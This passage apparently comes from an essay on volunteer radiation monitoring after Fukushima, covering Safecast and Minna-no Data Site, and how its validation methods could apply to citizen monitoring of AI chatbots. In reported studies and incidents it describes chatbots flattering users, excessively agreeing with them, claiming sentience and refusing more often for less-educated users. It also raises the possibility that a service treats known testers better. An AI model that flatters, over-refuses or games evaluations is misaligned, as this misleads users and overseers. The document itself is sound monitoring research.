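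A person therefore has to look at the log. Bonner replied in the same thread that moderators approved hundreds of logs by hand every day and flagged many others as problematic. Some volunteers had waited months. One of Villa's logs had been pending since January because he had forgotten to fill in its details, and nobody noticed until he asked in June. In April 2019 more than 450 logs were waiting, though Bonner pointed out that some people uploaded over 100 at a time. Safecast wanted better software rather than more moderators. Helebrant considered offering to help but felt that approving logs would be a conflict of interest for someone who also supplied them.

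Brown and colleagues had already called this vetting a single point of failure in 2017, when it typically took about 24 hours. A later failure affected logs that had already been approved. In *Time needed from submission of bGeigie data until it appears*, a thread from December 2024, Rob Oudendijk of Safecast explained that these logs were reaching the database but that the public map had not changed since September 2023. In October 2025, in McCormick's *Missing data* (2025), he told a volunteer who had not seen any new surveys appear in years that the map was "still in limbo". A replacement was running by March 2026, as Oudendijk announced in *You can load the Safecast Map as a layer in QGIS*. The data were safe throughout, but it must be hard to keep volunteering when your surveys don't appear on the map.

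The last check is to compare repeated measurements. Volunteers often measure the same places without coordinating, and Safecast staff look into readings that disagree. Brown and colleagues add the condition that volunteers must remain independent. This check can't be used for a street that only one person has visited, and it can miss an error shared by two meters of the same design. If the visits are a year apart, the readings may also differ because the radiation has changed.

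### Minna-no Data Site and its reference rice

Minna-no Data Site ("Everyone's Data Site"), another Japanese network, checks the people who measure as well as the data they send. It is a shared database for citizen laboratories that test food and soil. Parents, farmers and others founded more than 100 such laboratories after the accident. Abe (2023), in *Temporal Citizen Science After Fukushima*, explains that each laboratory developed its own method and format, so nobody could compare the results. The laboratories began planning the shared database in 2012 and opened it in 2013.

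To join, a laboratory has to measure a set of reference samples correctly and repeat the test every year. Nakamura (2026), in *市民が作る環境放射能データベース* ("An environmental radioactivity database made by citizens"), reports that commercial reference samples cost ¥100,000 to ¥500,000 each, so the network's volunteers made their own from brown rice that the accident had contaminated. They prepared samples at roughly 100, 50, 10 and 3 becquerels per kilogram (Bq/kg), where one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. The highest level matches Japan's limit for ordinary food. The reference values come from a germanium detector, which is much more precise than most of the laboratories' instruments.

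The network scores each result with

E = (x − X) / (2 × √(σ_x² + σ_X²))

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value, σ_x is the standard deviation of all the participating laboratories' results, and σ_X is the counting error of the reference. A score between −1 and 1 is a pass. Suppose that X is 50 Bq/kg, σ_x is 4 and σ_X is 1. A laboratory that reports 57 scores 0.85 and passes, while one that reports 60 scores 1.21 and fails. The test becomes more lenient if the laboratories disagree more with each other. With σ_x at 8, a result of 60 would score only 0.62.

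When a laboratory fails, somebody from the network visits to find out why. One laboratory had been putting a different amount of material in the container each time, and another had to move its instrument because the wall gave off gamma rays. Comparing results from many laboratories also exposed instrument faults that no single owner could have proved, and the network persuaded manufacturers to correct their software and recalibrate for the type of container in use. The reference rice shed bran and lost weight, so in 2022 the network sealed it in containers, coloured the containers to prevent mix-ups and measured the reference values again.

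For soil, the network also standardised how volunteers collected samples. They matched the government's method by digging 5 cm deep and taking one litre of soil, often in a milk carton. Minna no Data Site asked them to avoid drains, where caesium collects, and ground that had been decontaminated. It taught the method in more than 100 workshops and a cartoon manual. Between 2014 and 2017, about 4,000 people collected soil at some 3,400 places in 17 prefectures. Volunteers usually chose the exact spot, but the network set the number of samples for each area according to its size, population density and contamination.

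This care limits the volume of data. JDArchive's *Minna-no Data Site (Everyone's Data Site)* counts about 16,000 food, 3,400 soil and 1,700 other measurements by July 2019, when Safecast had tens of millions of readings. Even with this care, the food data isn't representative, because laboratories mostly test what people bring them. People brought less as public interest faded. *Changing perspectives* (2020) cites a member of a Nagoya laboratory who said that a binder of results that once filled in four months now lasted more than two years. Nakamura listed 25 participating laboratories in January 2026.

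A biased sample can still answer some questions. Of the 26 wild mushroom samples from the town of Minamiaizu in the database since 2020, six exceeded the limit of 100 Bq/kg, even though the town had no shipping restrictions. Volunteers had bought many of the samples online, so we can't conclude that 23% of the town's mushrooms are over the limit. But the six samples do show that people could buy mushrooms over the limit.

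### Why an AI network needs many accounts

Two people standing on the same pavement receive the same radiation dose rate, but they may get different models when they ask a chatbot the same question. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it switched free users to a smaller version once they reached their message limit. In January 2026 the company began estimating which ChatGPT users were under 18 and applying stricter settings to their accounts, with a later start in the European Union. A monitoring network with only one paid account in California would miss all of these differences.

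A user's history can also affect how readily a model agrees with them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and tested how models answered with and without that context. Memory profiles, which summarise information about the user, had the largest effect, increasing excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable after conversations unrelated to the user, so part of the effect may come from any long context.

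In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, presented in January 2026, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara put short invented biographies before factual questions to test whether a model's responses change with the user's background. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of questions from users described as less educated, non-native speakers of English, compared with 3.6% without a biography. That model is now old, and real users seldom introduce themselves this way, but a monitor that used only blank accounts would have reported the lower figure.

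A network should therefore use two kinds of account. New accounts with memory off are best for detecting a change in the service, because they remove most of the differences between volunteers. Volunteers' everyday accounts show what people receive in normal use, but the results vary more and the volunteers have less privacy.

### Volunteers who ask the same questions

The closest precedent is a study of search eng results. Before Germany's 2017 election, more than 4,000 people installed a browser plug-in that searched Google for the same 16 parties and politicians at fixed times and donated the results. Krafft, Gamer and Zweig compared the lists in *What did you see?* (2019). On average, fewer than two in ten results could have been personalised in searches for politicians, and at most four in ten in searches for parties. Many people had suspected that Google showed each voter very different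 results, which no single volunteer could have tested alone.

The volunteers were not a random sample of Germans, and people who install research software are probably more interested in technology than most. This bias matters less when everyone asks the same questions, because the organisers can directly measure how much the answers differ between accounts. But if nobody over 70 takes part, they still learn nothing about the answers that users of that age get.

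The privacy risk is fairly low because the network writes the prompts, but replies can still reveal personal information. A chatbot with memory may answer a standard question about painkillers by mentioning the volunteer's kidney disease, which the network would then store in its public record of raw replies. Volunteers should read each reply before they send it and mark anything they remove, since an unmarked deletion would alter the data.

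An AI network could also borrow Minna-no Data Site's entry test. It could run its own small chatbot and ask each new volunteer to put ten prompts through it, then check the server's log to see whether the volunteer had started a new conversation each time and copied the text exactly. The volunteer could then label 50 stored replies whose categories experienced members had already agreed on. Volunteers could start testing real services once they passed, and would get help if they failed, as the laboratories did.

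Upload checks would be simple to write and could flag a missing account type, an empty reply or a prompt that differs from the official wording. A moderator could then review anything odd without knowing which company's chatbot produced it. The moderator should keep surprising replies unless the volunteer made a mistake, for the same reason that Safecast should keep the readings from Orvieto. Deliberate fakes need other defences.

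### Donated conversations

Real conversations can cover questions that nobody thought to include in a fixed set of prompts. The best-known collection is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The researchers offered free access to OpenAI's models through their website to people who agreed to share their conversations. They collected about a million conversations from about 200,000 internet addresses, and automatic classifiers flagged roughly 10% of users' messages as toxic. A 2025 update made 3.2 million conversations public after removing toxic ones.

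WildChat records what people asked a chatbot they could use free and without an account. This access attracted many people who work with technology, and perhaps some who wanted to ask things they wouldn't ask under their own name. The models ran through the API, so the replies don't show how the ChatGPT app behaved. Users also asked different things each month, so a rise in refusals could come from the questions rather than the model. This makes the collection better for finding topics to add to a probe set than for detecting changes in a model.

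Other collections take conversations from the apps themselves. *ShareChat* (2025) gathered about 143,000 conversations from five services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using links that people had made public. The conversations include the surrounding features that WildChat lacks, but people tend to share ones that are funny, impressive or alarming.

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) obtained 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages. The logs are strong evidence that such conversations happen, and they show them in detail that a probe set could hardly match. They don't show how common such conversations are, because the researchers recruited people who reported harm.

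The main drawback of all these collections is the loss of privacy. Software removed names and other identifying details from WildChat, but *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) still found personal information in 48% of its translation requests and 16% of its code-editing requests. People paste in an email or a file without thinking about who else it mentions. The paper also found sensitive subjects, such as sexual preferences and drug use, that a filter for names and phone numbers would not catch. A patients' group would do better to collect only the questions, rewrite them without personal details and add them to its list.

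### Browser extensions

A browser extension can record what happens during ordinary use, so volunteers don't have to copy and paste anything. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, released the RegretsReporter extension in 2020 so that people could report YouTube videos they wished they hadn't watched. Its *YouTube Regrets* (2021) describes 3,362 reports, which came from only about 4% of the more than 37,000 people who had installed the extension. YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos, and the rate of reports was 60% higher in countries where English isn't a primary language.

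These findings helped identify what to investigate, but volunteers chose whether to take part and which videos to report as regrets. Mozilla designed its next study, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), to depend less on those choices. The extension added a button to YouTube for rejecting videos and randomly assigned volunteers to groups. The button looked the same to everyone, but it sent YouTube a different signal for each group, or no signal at all. The study covered 22,722 people and more than 567 million recommendations. Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43% of similar unwanted recommendations, while clicking "dislike" prevented 12%.

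The volunteers still weren't typical YouTube users, but random assignment made the groups comparable. An AI network could do the same by randomly choosing which volunteers switch memory off before they run the medical questions. If refusal rates then differed between the groups by more than chance would explain, memory would be the likely cause, even if the volunteers weren't typical users.

A browser extension that can read a chatbot's page can also read everything else the user discusses there. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, an extension with more than six million users, had been collecting users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots and passing them on for marketing. Volunteers will need to trust a monitoring network a great deal to give its extension the same permission. The network could limit the risk by publishing the extension's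 code and having it run only the set prompts, in a new conversation, when the volunteer presses a button.

### What a thousand readings are worth

Replies from one volunteer's account tend to resemble each other, because they share a plan, a country and a history. This reduces the amount of information in them, just as repeating a question does. Suppose that ten volunteers send 100 readings each and that the correlation between readings from the same person is 0.05. The formula given earlier for repeated questions then yields

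1,000 / [1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05] = 1,000 / 5.95 ≈ 168

If 10% of the 1,000 replies are refusals, a volunteer who treated all the replies as independent would report a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 4.5.

Recruiting more volunteers helps much more than asking existing ones to do more. When volunteers send unequal numbers of reports, m in the formula becomes the sum of their squared totals divided by the sum of their totals, which gives busy volunteers a large influence.

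| Who sent the readings | Readings | Independent readings they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 volunteers, 100 each | 1,000 | 168 |
| 10 volunteers, 200 each | 2,000 | 183 |
| 100 volunteers, 10 each | 1,000 | 690 |
| 1 volunteer with 550 and 9 with 50 each | 1,000 | 58 |

With a correlation of 0.05, ten people can provide the equivalent of at most 200 independent readings, however many they send. At that correlation, the 19 people in the study of delusional conversations could provide at most 380, despite their 391,562 messages. In the last row, which resembles Safecast's distribution of accounts, the network can recover most of the loss by calculating each volunteer's refusal rate and then averaging the ten rates. The same readings are then equivalent to about 149 independent readings instead of 58.

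Comparisons over time are easier, because an account that always gets more refusals than others does so in both months, and the difference cancels out. This works only if the same people take part both times. Suppose 50 free users see a refusal rate of 20% and 50 paying users see 10%, for an average of 15%. If half the paying users drop out before the next test, the average rises to 16.7% although the chatbot hasn't changed. The patients' group should therefore base any claim of change on members who ran the questions both times, and report how many dropped out.

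## Checking volunteer readings against official data

Safecast designed its system to become more accurate as volunteers repeat measurements with several meters. Repetition reduces random errors, but it can't remove errors that all the meters share or that arise because most volunteers measure from cars. Finding those errors requires comparing the readings with measurements someone else took by a different method. Researchers have compared Safecast's readings with government surveys of Fukushima Prefecture several times. The two sources agreed well on where the contamination was, but less well on how strong it was.

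### The American aerial survey

The US National Nuclear Security Administration's *US DOE/NNSA Response to 2011 Fukushima Incident* contains fallout measurements from flights between 2 April and 9 May 2011, when a small plane carried large sodium iodide crystals over the region. Coletti, Hultquist and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Safecast data by comparisons to a U. S. Department of Energy*, compared these official values with Safecast readings from three months of 2011. They had reason to doubt the Safecast readings, since volunteers of varying skill assemble the meters and may not use them properly. The two datasets were highly correlated, though the official values were generally higher. Coletti and colleagues concluded that the correlation alone made Safecast a viable source for detecting and monitoring fallout in an emergency.

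The official values were not direct readings of the dose rate on the ground either. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) converts counts from an aircraft with a formula that amounts to

exposure rate at 1 m = (G − B) × exp[a(z − z₀)] / k

where G is the count rate in the air, B is the part that comes from the aircraft, radon and cosmic rays, z is the altitude, z₀ is the planned altitude, and a describes how quickly air absorbs the radiation. Surveyors obtain the conversion factor k by taking several measurements on the ground and comparing them with the counts above. If the ground teams had measured spots 20% cleaner than the surrounding land, every value on the aerial map would be 20% too low.

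An aircraft averages over a wide area that includes fields and woods, while volunteers mostly measured roads, where rain had washed some of the caesium away. So the volunteers' readings would probably have been lower than the official ones even if both were correct.

Hultquist and Cervone (2018), in *Citizen monitoring during hazards*, compared Safecast's readings more carefully with aerial data that the American and Japanese governments had collected jointly. They converted Safecast's counts into the governments' units, allowed for natural background radiation and corrected for the decay of caesium between the two measurement dates. They then compared the sources at several spatial resolutions and found similar patterns and statistically significant correlations.

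Such comparisons don't validate individual readings, as *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate the Spatial Distribution of Crowdsourced Radiation Measurements* (2021) notes. The paper averages the volunteers' data over 500-metre squares. Near the plant, the squares with the highest averages, up to 24 µSv/h, had relatively few readings, and many bordered squares with none. Safecast's data from 2011 therefore can't show whether volunteers found the real peaks. The aircraft, by contrast, covered the area in regular strips.

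### Correlation and agreement

Correlation measures whether two sets of readings rise and fall together. Suppose the official dose rates at three playgrounds are 1, 2 and 4 µSv/h, and volunteers measure 0.7, 1.4 and 2.8. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet every volunteer reading is 30% below the official one. A town that can afford to clean only one playground could use either set to choose the worst. But a town that closes any playground above 3 µSv/h would close the third if it used the official readings and leave it open if it used the volunteers' readings.

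One measure that takes such differences into account is the concordance coefficient:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of A + variance of B + squared difference between the means)

It equals 1 only if the two sets are identical. For the three playgrounds it is 0.78. The average difference or ratio is often more useful because it shows how far apart the readings are and in which direction.

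A high correlation is also easier to get when the true values vary widely. Dose rates in Fukushima Prefecture in 2011 ranged from about 0.1 µSv/h to more than 20, and even a poor meter would show the difference. If the refusal rates of five chatbots all lie between 10% and 15%, two competent groups of testers might rank them quite differently. Their results would then correlate weakly, even if the two groups' figures for each chatbot differed by no more than two or three points.

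### Seven comparisons with government cars

The best published figures on agreement come from Nursal, Okuda and Yamada's *Potential of Crowdsourcing Approach on Monitoring Radioactivity in Fukushima Prefecture* (2016). They compared Safecast with KURAMA, a system developed at Kyoto University that the government used to measure radiation from cars. Both sets of readings were taken from roads, so this comparison is fairer than one with aircraft readings. Nursal and colleagues divided the prefecture into 100-metre squares, averaged the readings in each, and matched seven government surveys from 2011 to 2013 with Safecast data from around the same dates.

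For each survey, they fitted a straight line to predict Safecast's value from the government's. A slope of 1 would mean that Safecast's value rose by 1 µSv/h for each 1 µSv/h rise in the government's. They also fitted lines between the first survey and each later one to estimate how far radiation had fallen.

| Government survey | Slope of Safecast against government | Fall since June 2011, government | Fall since June 2011, Safecast |
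|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | 0.65 | | |
| December 2011 | 0.56 | 25% | 34% |
| March 2012 | 0.51 | 36% | 50% |
| August–October 2012 | 0.70 | 46% | 47% |
| November–December 2012 | 0.38 | 56% | 64% |
| June–August 2013 | 0.68 | 60% | 65% |
| November–December 2013 | 0.48 | 61% | 72% |

The correlations were strong, but the slopes were far below 1, at 0.38 to 0.70. Those slopes correspond to Safecast values 30 to 62% lower than the government's. Nursal and colleagues describe the values as 40 to 70% lower, so they seem to have misread the slopes.

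Part of the gap may come from the regression method, which treats the government's value for each square as exact. If it isn't, for instance because the two cars took different roads through the same square, the fitted line comes out too flat. The strong correlations limit this effect, so most of the gap is probably real.

Nursal and colleagues suspected two main causes. Volunteers usually hang the meter on a side window, where the car and the meter's steel back shield it from some of the radiation. Snow on the ground also blocks radiation, and the government had corrected its data for this but Safecast had not. The table supports the snow explanation, since all three surveys between June and October have slopes of at least 0.65 and all four from the colder months have slopes of 0.56 or less.

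The two sources agreed more closely on the trend. By August to October 2012, radiation had fallen by 46% according to the government and 47% according to the volunteers. The largest disagreement, 14 percentage points, came in March. A meter that always reads 35% low still gives the right percentage fall, as long as volunteers mount it the same way and measure in similar conditions each time. Volunteers monitoring an AI model could likewise get its refusal rate wrong and still be right that it had doubled.

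### The dispute over two kinds of caesium

In *Calibration of Safecast dose rate measurements*, Cervone and Hultquist (2018) reported an error in the opposite direction. They used the American survey to calibrate Safecast readings from 2011 to 2016, and found that Safecast's fixed conversion from counts to dose rate gave higher values than the official measurements. They attributed this to the changing mix of caesium-134 and caesium-137, and proposed a conversion that varies with time.

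The accident released roughly equal amounts of the two isotopes, measured in decays per second. Caesium-134 loses half its activity in about two years and caesium-137 in about 30, but each decay of caesium-134 contributes more to the dose rate. At first it produced about 73% of the caesium dose. If decay were the only thing that reduced the radiation, the dose rate after t years, as a share of its original value, would be

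0.73 × 2^(−t/2.06) + 0.27 × 2^(−t/30.1)

After five years, radioactive decay reduces the dose rate from Fukushima's mix of caesium-134 and caesium-137 to 38% of its initial level. Treating all the caesium as caesium-137 would give 89%, so anyone who compares a 2011 survey with a 2016 reading has to account for the mix.

Cervone and Hultquist expected the effect to become negligible after 2020. An earlier conference version, *Analysis and calibration of Safecasta data relative to the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident* (2017), gave the date as 2030. By the formula above, caesium-134 would still supply about 14% of the caesium dose in 2020 but less than 1% in 2030, so which date is right depends on how large an error counts as negligible.

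Safecast had been in contact with data researchers at Pennsylvania State University, where Cervone and Hultquist worked. A photograph in the report by Brown and colleagues shows the two groups meeting at a conference in April 2017. But Safecast objected strongly to the calibration paper. Its *Rebuttal of “Calibration of Safecast dose rate measurements”* described the paper as flawed and based on "several crucial misunderstandings". Safecast, which called publishing a detailed critique an unusual step, posted the rebuttal on its public forum and invited others to join the discussion. The journal published a one-page reply, *Response to critique of article “Calibration of Safecast dose rate measurements”*, in February 2019.

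The mix of caesium isotopes is unlikely to cause a large error in the meter itself. A Geiger counter's conversion factor depends on the energy of the gamma rays. Caesium-134's main gamma rays have energies of 605 and 796 kiloelectronvolts, on either side of caesium-137's 662, so the correct factor should change only slightly as the isotope mix changes. The mix matters a great deal for projecting an old survey forward, but much less for converting current counts into a dose rate.

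The opposite errors in the 2017 and 2018 papers may both be real. The lines that Nursal and colleagues fitted don't pass through zero. They start at between 0.06 and 0.17 µSv/h, perhaps because Safecast's meters register cosmic rays that the government's detectors were not designed to detect. Suppose that the relationship is

Safecast = 0.1 + 0.6 × official

Safecast's reading is 1.3 µSv/h where the official value is 2 µSv/h (35% lower), and 0.16 µSv/h where the official value is 0.1 µSv/h (60% higher). The two agree at 0.25 µSv/h.

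Coletti and colleagues used data from 2011, when contamination was at its worst, while Cervone and Hultquist included years in which levels had fallen across much of the prefecture. A street at 0.6 µSv/h in 2011 would have given a Safecast reading of 0.46, which is too low, but after the level had fallen to 0.2, the reading would have been 0.22, which is too high. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Cervone and Hultquist allowed for normal background radiation. The volunteers' equipment also changed over those years.

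### How to calibrate without losing independence

Even a sound recalibration to government data would make volunteer readings less useful as an independent check on that data. Dividing the volunteers' readings at the three playgrounds by 0.7 makes them match the official figures exactly. But if the official figures were only half the true values, the adjusted readings would be too, and comparing the two would not reveal the error.

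A single conversion factor preserves the relative differences between the volunteers' readings, so if the government had reported 1 µSv/h at the third playground instead of 4, the volunteers' reading there would still stand out. A factor that changes with time preserves less, because it pulls the volunteers' trend towards the decline that the calibration model predicts. This makes it harder for them to show that radiation is falling faster or more slowly than officials expect.

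Keeping the raw counts prevents permanent damage, because anyone can calculate the dose rate both ways. It is better to calibrate both instruments against something that neither side controls. Laboratories have tested Safecast's meters with known sources, and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's page *Radioactivity and Air Dose Rate* describes a similar test of the government's newer car system with a standard radiation source. A committee of outside experts also checked whether the measurements were valid.

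Two groups can also measure the same place at the same time, so that any difference in their results can't be due to the date or location. Governments do this with each other. Wasiolek and Halevy's *AMS/IAEC Joint Comparison Study Report* describes a week in June 2013 when American and Israeli teams brought their aerial systems to the Nevada National Security Site to compare how the systems responded.

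CuriousNoses, a volunteer air pollution project in Flanders, Belgium, used joint measurement on a large scale. Its first campaign, in 2016, involved 2,000 people in Antwerp, and it recruited 20,000 across the region for a campaign in May 2018. Each household paid €10 for a kit and attached two small tubes to a sign outside the home. The tubes absorb nitrogen dioxide, a gas from traffic. The organisers calibrated the results against measurements at the Flanders Environment Agency's reference stations.

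CuriousNoses therefore depended on the agency's instruments at a few stations for accuracy, but independently measured thousands of streets that had no station. Any error in the agency's instruments would also make the volunteers' results wrong. As long as the instruments were accurate, the volunteers could show if the agency's estimates for ordinary streets were wrong. The organisers wanted data that nobody would question, and air quality became a major topic in that year's local elections.

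Safecast volunteers can also check one another without official data. Xin (2021), in *Anomaly detection for volunteered geographic information*, grouped readings from the same 100-metre square and roughly the same weeks, then rejected values outside the range that at least three volunteers had recorded. The rule counts people instead of readings, so one volunteer who submits many readings can't override the others. Xin tested the rule against the government's car surveys in squares where it had found anomalies. With at least two volunteers in a square, the unfiltered readings differed from the official values by 0.124 µSv/h on average. With three or more, the difference was less than half as large.

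That result is less impressive than it sounds because the squares with three volunteers were mostly in populated places where radiation was low, averaging 0.151 µSv/h, which left less room for error. The filter itself improved accuracy only marginally, partly because Safecast's moderators had already removed the worst readings.

Xin also tried the method on 60 uploads that moderators had rejected for abnormally high values. It could check only two of them, because the other 58 had no suitable readings from another volunteer nearby, but it identified both correctly. An AI monitoring network has a large advantage here, because 20 volunteers can easily send the same prompt to the same service on the same day.

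### Which official AI results can outsiders check?

Safecast's validators could download the government's measurements. For AI models, official results exist in several forms, and outsiders can repeat only some of them.

The UK AI Security Institute publishes detailed results. It reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (1 December 2026) that the two OpenAI models broke into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. It gave the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra, $168, and disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. It also stated that the models' safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network.

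Volunteers can read this and argue about what it means, but they can't repeat the test because they have neither the simulated network nor versions of the models without safeguards. There are obvious reasons not to release either. Some of the institute's other work is easier to repeat. Its evaluation software, Inspect, has been open source since 2024, and volunteers can use it to run tests whose questions are public. Their results would apply to the public version of a model, which may differ from the one the institute tested.

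The US government has been much less open. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. The government may be testing the models very competently, but volunteers can't compare their readings with results they haven't seen, or find out which risks the tests cover. People in Fukushima were in a similar position in the first weeks after the accident, when officials had measurements they had not yet published.

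System cards fall between these two cases. Most companies publish numbers, but Abraham and Bucknall found that an outsider usually can't connect those numbers to the model the public uses.

A joint test would be the equivalent of placing two radiation meters at one spot. The company and the volunteers would agree on a list of prompts, send them to the same model snapshot with the same settings in the same hour, and publish all the replies. Suppose each side sends 400 prompts, and the company reports a refusal rate of 12% while the volunteers report 16%. The volunteers then apply their own scoring rule to the company's replies and get 15%. Three of the four percentage points come from scoring, and the remaining point is well within the random variation expected from 400 replies. Without the company's replies, the two sides might never settle what caused the gap.

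A joint test has a weakness, because the company knows when it will take place. Volunteers should treat it as a check on their method and keep taking their ordinary readings at other times. They should also avoid adjusting their scoring rule to make their refusal rate match the one in the system card, since they could then no longer find an error in the card.

An independent research group could act as a third reference. It could run the same prompts through its own account and score all three sets of replies without knowing which came from whom. Universities could do this at little cost.

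### When a provider's account supports the users

Providers sometimes publish an explanation after users complain. These explanations are the closest thing to an official record of what happened inside a service on a given date, so monitors can use them to check roughly how reliable complaints are.

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update is the simplest case. The company released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. In May, it confirmed the complaints and gave a likely cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seems to have weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Users in a small trial before the launch had liked the new version, and OpenAI trusted those results over some expert testers, who had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. A volunteer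 probe set of 50 questions that invite flattery might have given those testers the evidence they needed.

Anthropic's three faults in August and September 2025 were much harder to detect from outside. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced one to a routing error that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. The error began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of those requests. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third made some servers drop the most probable token when choosing the next one.

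Volunteers would have had almost no chance of noticing the routing error at first. Suppose 10% of correctly routed answers fail a test and 50% of misrouted ones do. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 10.3%. By the earlier formula for comparing two refusal rates, the volunteers would need about 140,000 prompts in each period to detect this increase reliably. At 16% misrouted, the failure rate rises to 16.4%, and about 435 prompts would be enough, though the volunteers would have to send them within that hour.

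Those calculations assume that each request is equally likely to be misrouted, but once the system had sent a user's request to the wrong kind of server, it tended to send the follow-ups there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Volunteers testing through one account would probably have missed the fault, but with 100 accounts they might have noticed a few performing much worse than the rest.

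The users had noticed a real problem, but some wrongly suspected Anthropic of deliberately serving a worse model at busy times. The company replied that it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Outsiders can't verify this, although the faults it described do fit what users saw. Anthropic also said that its privacy rules had limited its engineers' access to the conversations users were complaining about. A public archive of timestamped prompts and replies would have given the engineers examples to work from.

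The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 were also justified. They would not have formed a clear pattern, because the three changes behind them, described earlier, began on different dates and one affected only some sessions.

### Complaints that nobody confirmed

These three cases give too favourable a picture of complaints, because companies rarely publish a long account when they don't find a fault. Complaints that don't lead to a finding are common but poorly documented.

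In August 2024, many users thought that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become worse. Alex Albert of Anthropic replied that an initial investigation had found no widespread issues, and that the company had not changed the model or the system that served it. This is probably the clearest example of a provider directly contradicting a complaint. His reply doesn't prove that the users were wrong, because Anthropic's own evaluations failed to detect real faults a year later.

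Late in 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy and was leaving tasks unfinished. OpenAI answered in December that it had not updated the model since 11 November. Some people then suggested that GPT-4 had learned from its training data that people do less work in December. Rob Lynch, a developer, tested this by telling the model through the API that the date was in either May or December, and collected 477 answers for each. The December answers averaged 4,086 characters, about 5% fewer than the May average of 4,298. Ars Technica reported this result and noted that another researcher, Ian Arawjo, could not reproduce it with statistical significance.

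Unlike most complainants, Lynch stated a testable claim, collected hundreds of answers and described his method well enough for others to try it. The failed replication leaves the holiday theory with little support. The original complaint about laziness has more support, because in January 2024 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo that it said was meant to reduce the problem.

Users may also notice more faults because they use a model more. Peter Welinder, then a vice president at OpenAI, suggested this in July 2023 when he denied that the company had made GPT-4 "dumber". Within days, Chen and colleagues published evidence that the model's behaviour had changed between March and June. Both could be right, because a model's behaviour can change without its ability declining.

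A complaint such as "they've made it worse to save money" makes three claims: that the answers changed, that they got worse, and that the company did this deliberately to save money. Volunteers can test the first and sometimes the second, but they have almost no way to test the third. A network that included the third claim in its reports could lose the argument even if it was right about the change.

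### Keeping score

A network can find out how often its alarms are right if it records each one publicly before asking the provider about it. Suppose it raises 20 alarms in a year, and providers confirm eight, deny three and don't answer about the other nine. If the providers' answers are truthful, between 40% and 85% of the alarms were correct. Publishing that range, though it is wide, is more honest than publishing only the eight confirmed alarms. The network should also keep the three denials on the record in case a later account reverses one.

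Volunteers can use change logs to find out how many real changes the network misses. DeepSeek's log lists ten successive releases under one alias, so there were nine switches with known dates. If volunteers had monitored that alias throughout and raised an alarm within a day of seven of the switches, their detection rate for that kind of change would be 78%. They still wouldn't know how well they detect smaller changes, such as a new filter. Alarms on other dates would be hard to classify, because a company may change its service without logging it.

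## Keeping access and preventing manipulation

Volunteers can measure radiation without the reactor owner's approval, and contaminated soil gives off the same gamma rays whoever holds the meter. But they can reach a commercial AI model only through accounts that the provider can close, under terms that the provider writes. The provider also receives every question before the model answers it, so it could give known testers better service than other users.

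Volkswagen similarly installed software in about 11 million diesel vehicles to recognise the official laboratory test and fully switch on the emission controls only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University found early evidence of this by measuring exhaust from cars on ordinary roads.

### Obstruction in Japan

Japanese officials got in the way of people who measured radiation, but it is less clear that they ever banned it. Martin Fackler, reporting for The New York Times in 2025, wrote that the government "at first tried to prohibit nonprofessionals from measuring radiation", but he did not cite a law or an order. If officials attempted a ban, it did not stop Safecast, the best-known group. Its volunteers drove around Koriyama with a meter six weeks after the accident and published what they found, and local governments later worked with them.

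The better documented cases involve scientists whose employers pressured them. Shinzo Kimura quit a government research institute that had tried to block him from measuring radiation around the Fukushima plant. *Japanese Government Squelching Efforts to Measure Fukushima Meltdown* (McNeill, 2014) reports that in 2011 the director general of the government's Meteorological Research Institute asked Michio Aoyama, a senior scientist there, to take his name off an article he was about to publish in Nature on radioactive caesium in the Pacific. He did, and the article never appeared. Aoyama also knew of several professors whose superiors had told them not to measure radiation in the prefectures around Fukushima. He attributed this to official timidity rather than a conspiracy, and he went on to publish eight papers on related subjects.

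Citizen monitors mostly met with disdain. Fackler describes how official scientists dismissed the mothers who founded Tarachine, a laboratory in Iwaki, and how neighbours worried that its results would lead to discrimination against them. The mothers taught themselves to use the machines from English manuals, and within a month they had a three-month waiting list.

Kimura could still use his instruments after he quit, and he moved to Fukushima and taught residents to make their own maps. A volunteer who loses access to an AI service can no longer measure it.

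### What the terms of service prohibit

Companies can restrict testing through their terms of service. Six of the nine companies in the Silent Updates Scorecard have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Abraham and Bucknall found the clearest wording at Cohere, which prohibits using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five have broader clauses against using the service to build competing products. A patients' group isn't building a competing product, so those clauses probably don't apply to it, but a cautious lawyer might still advise it to ask the company.

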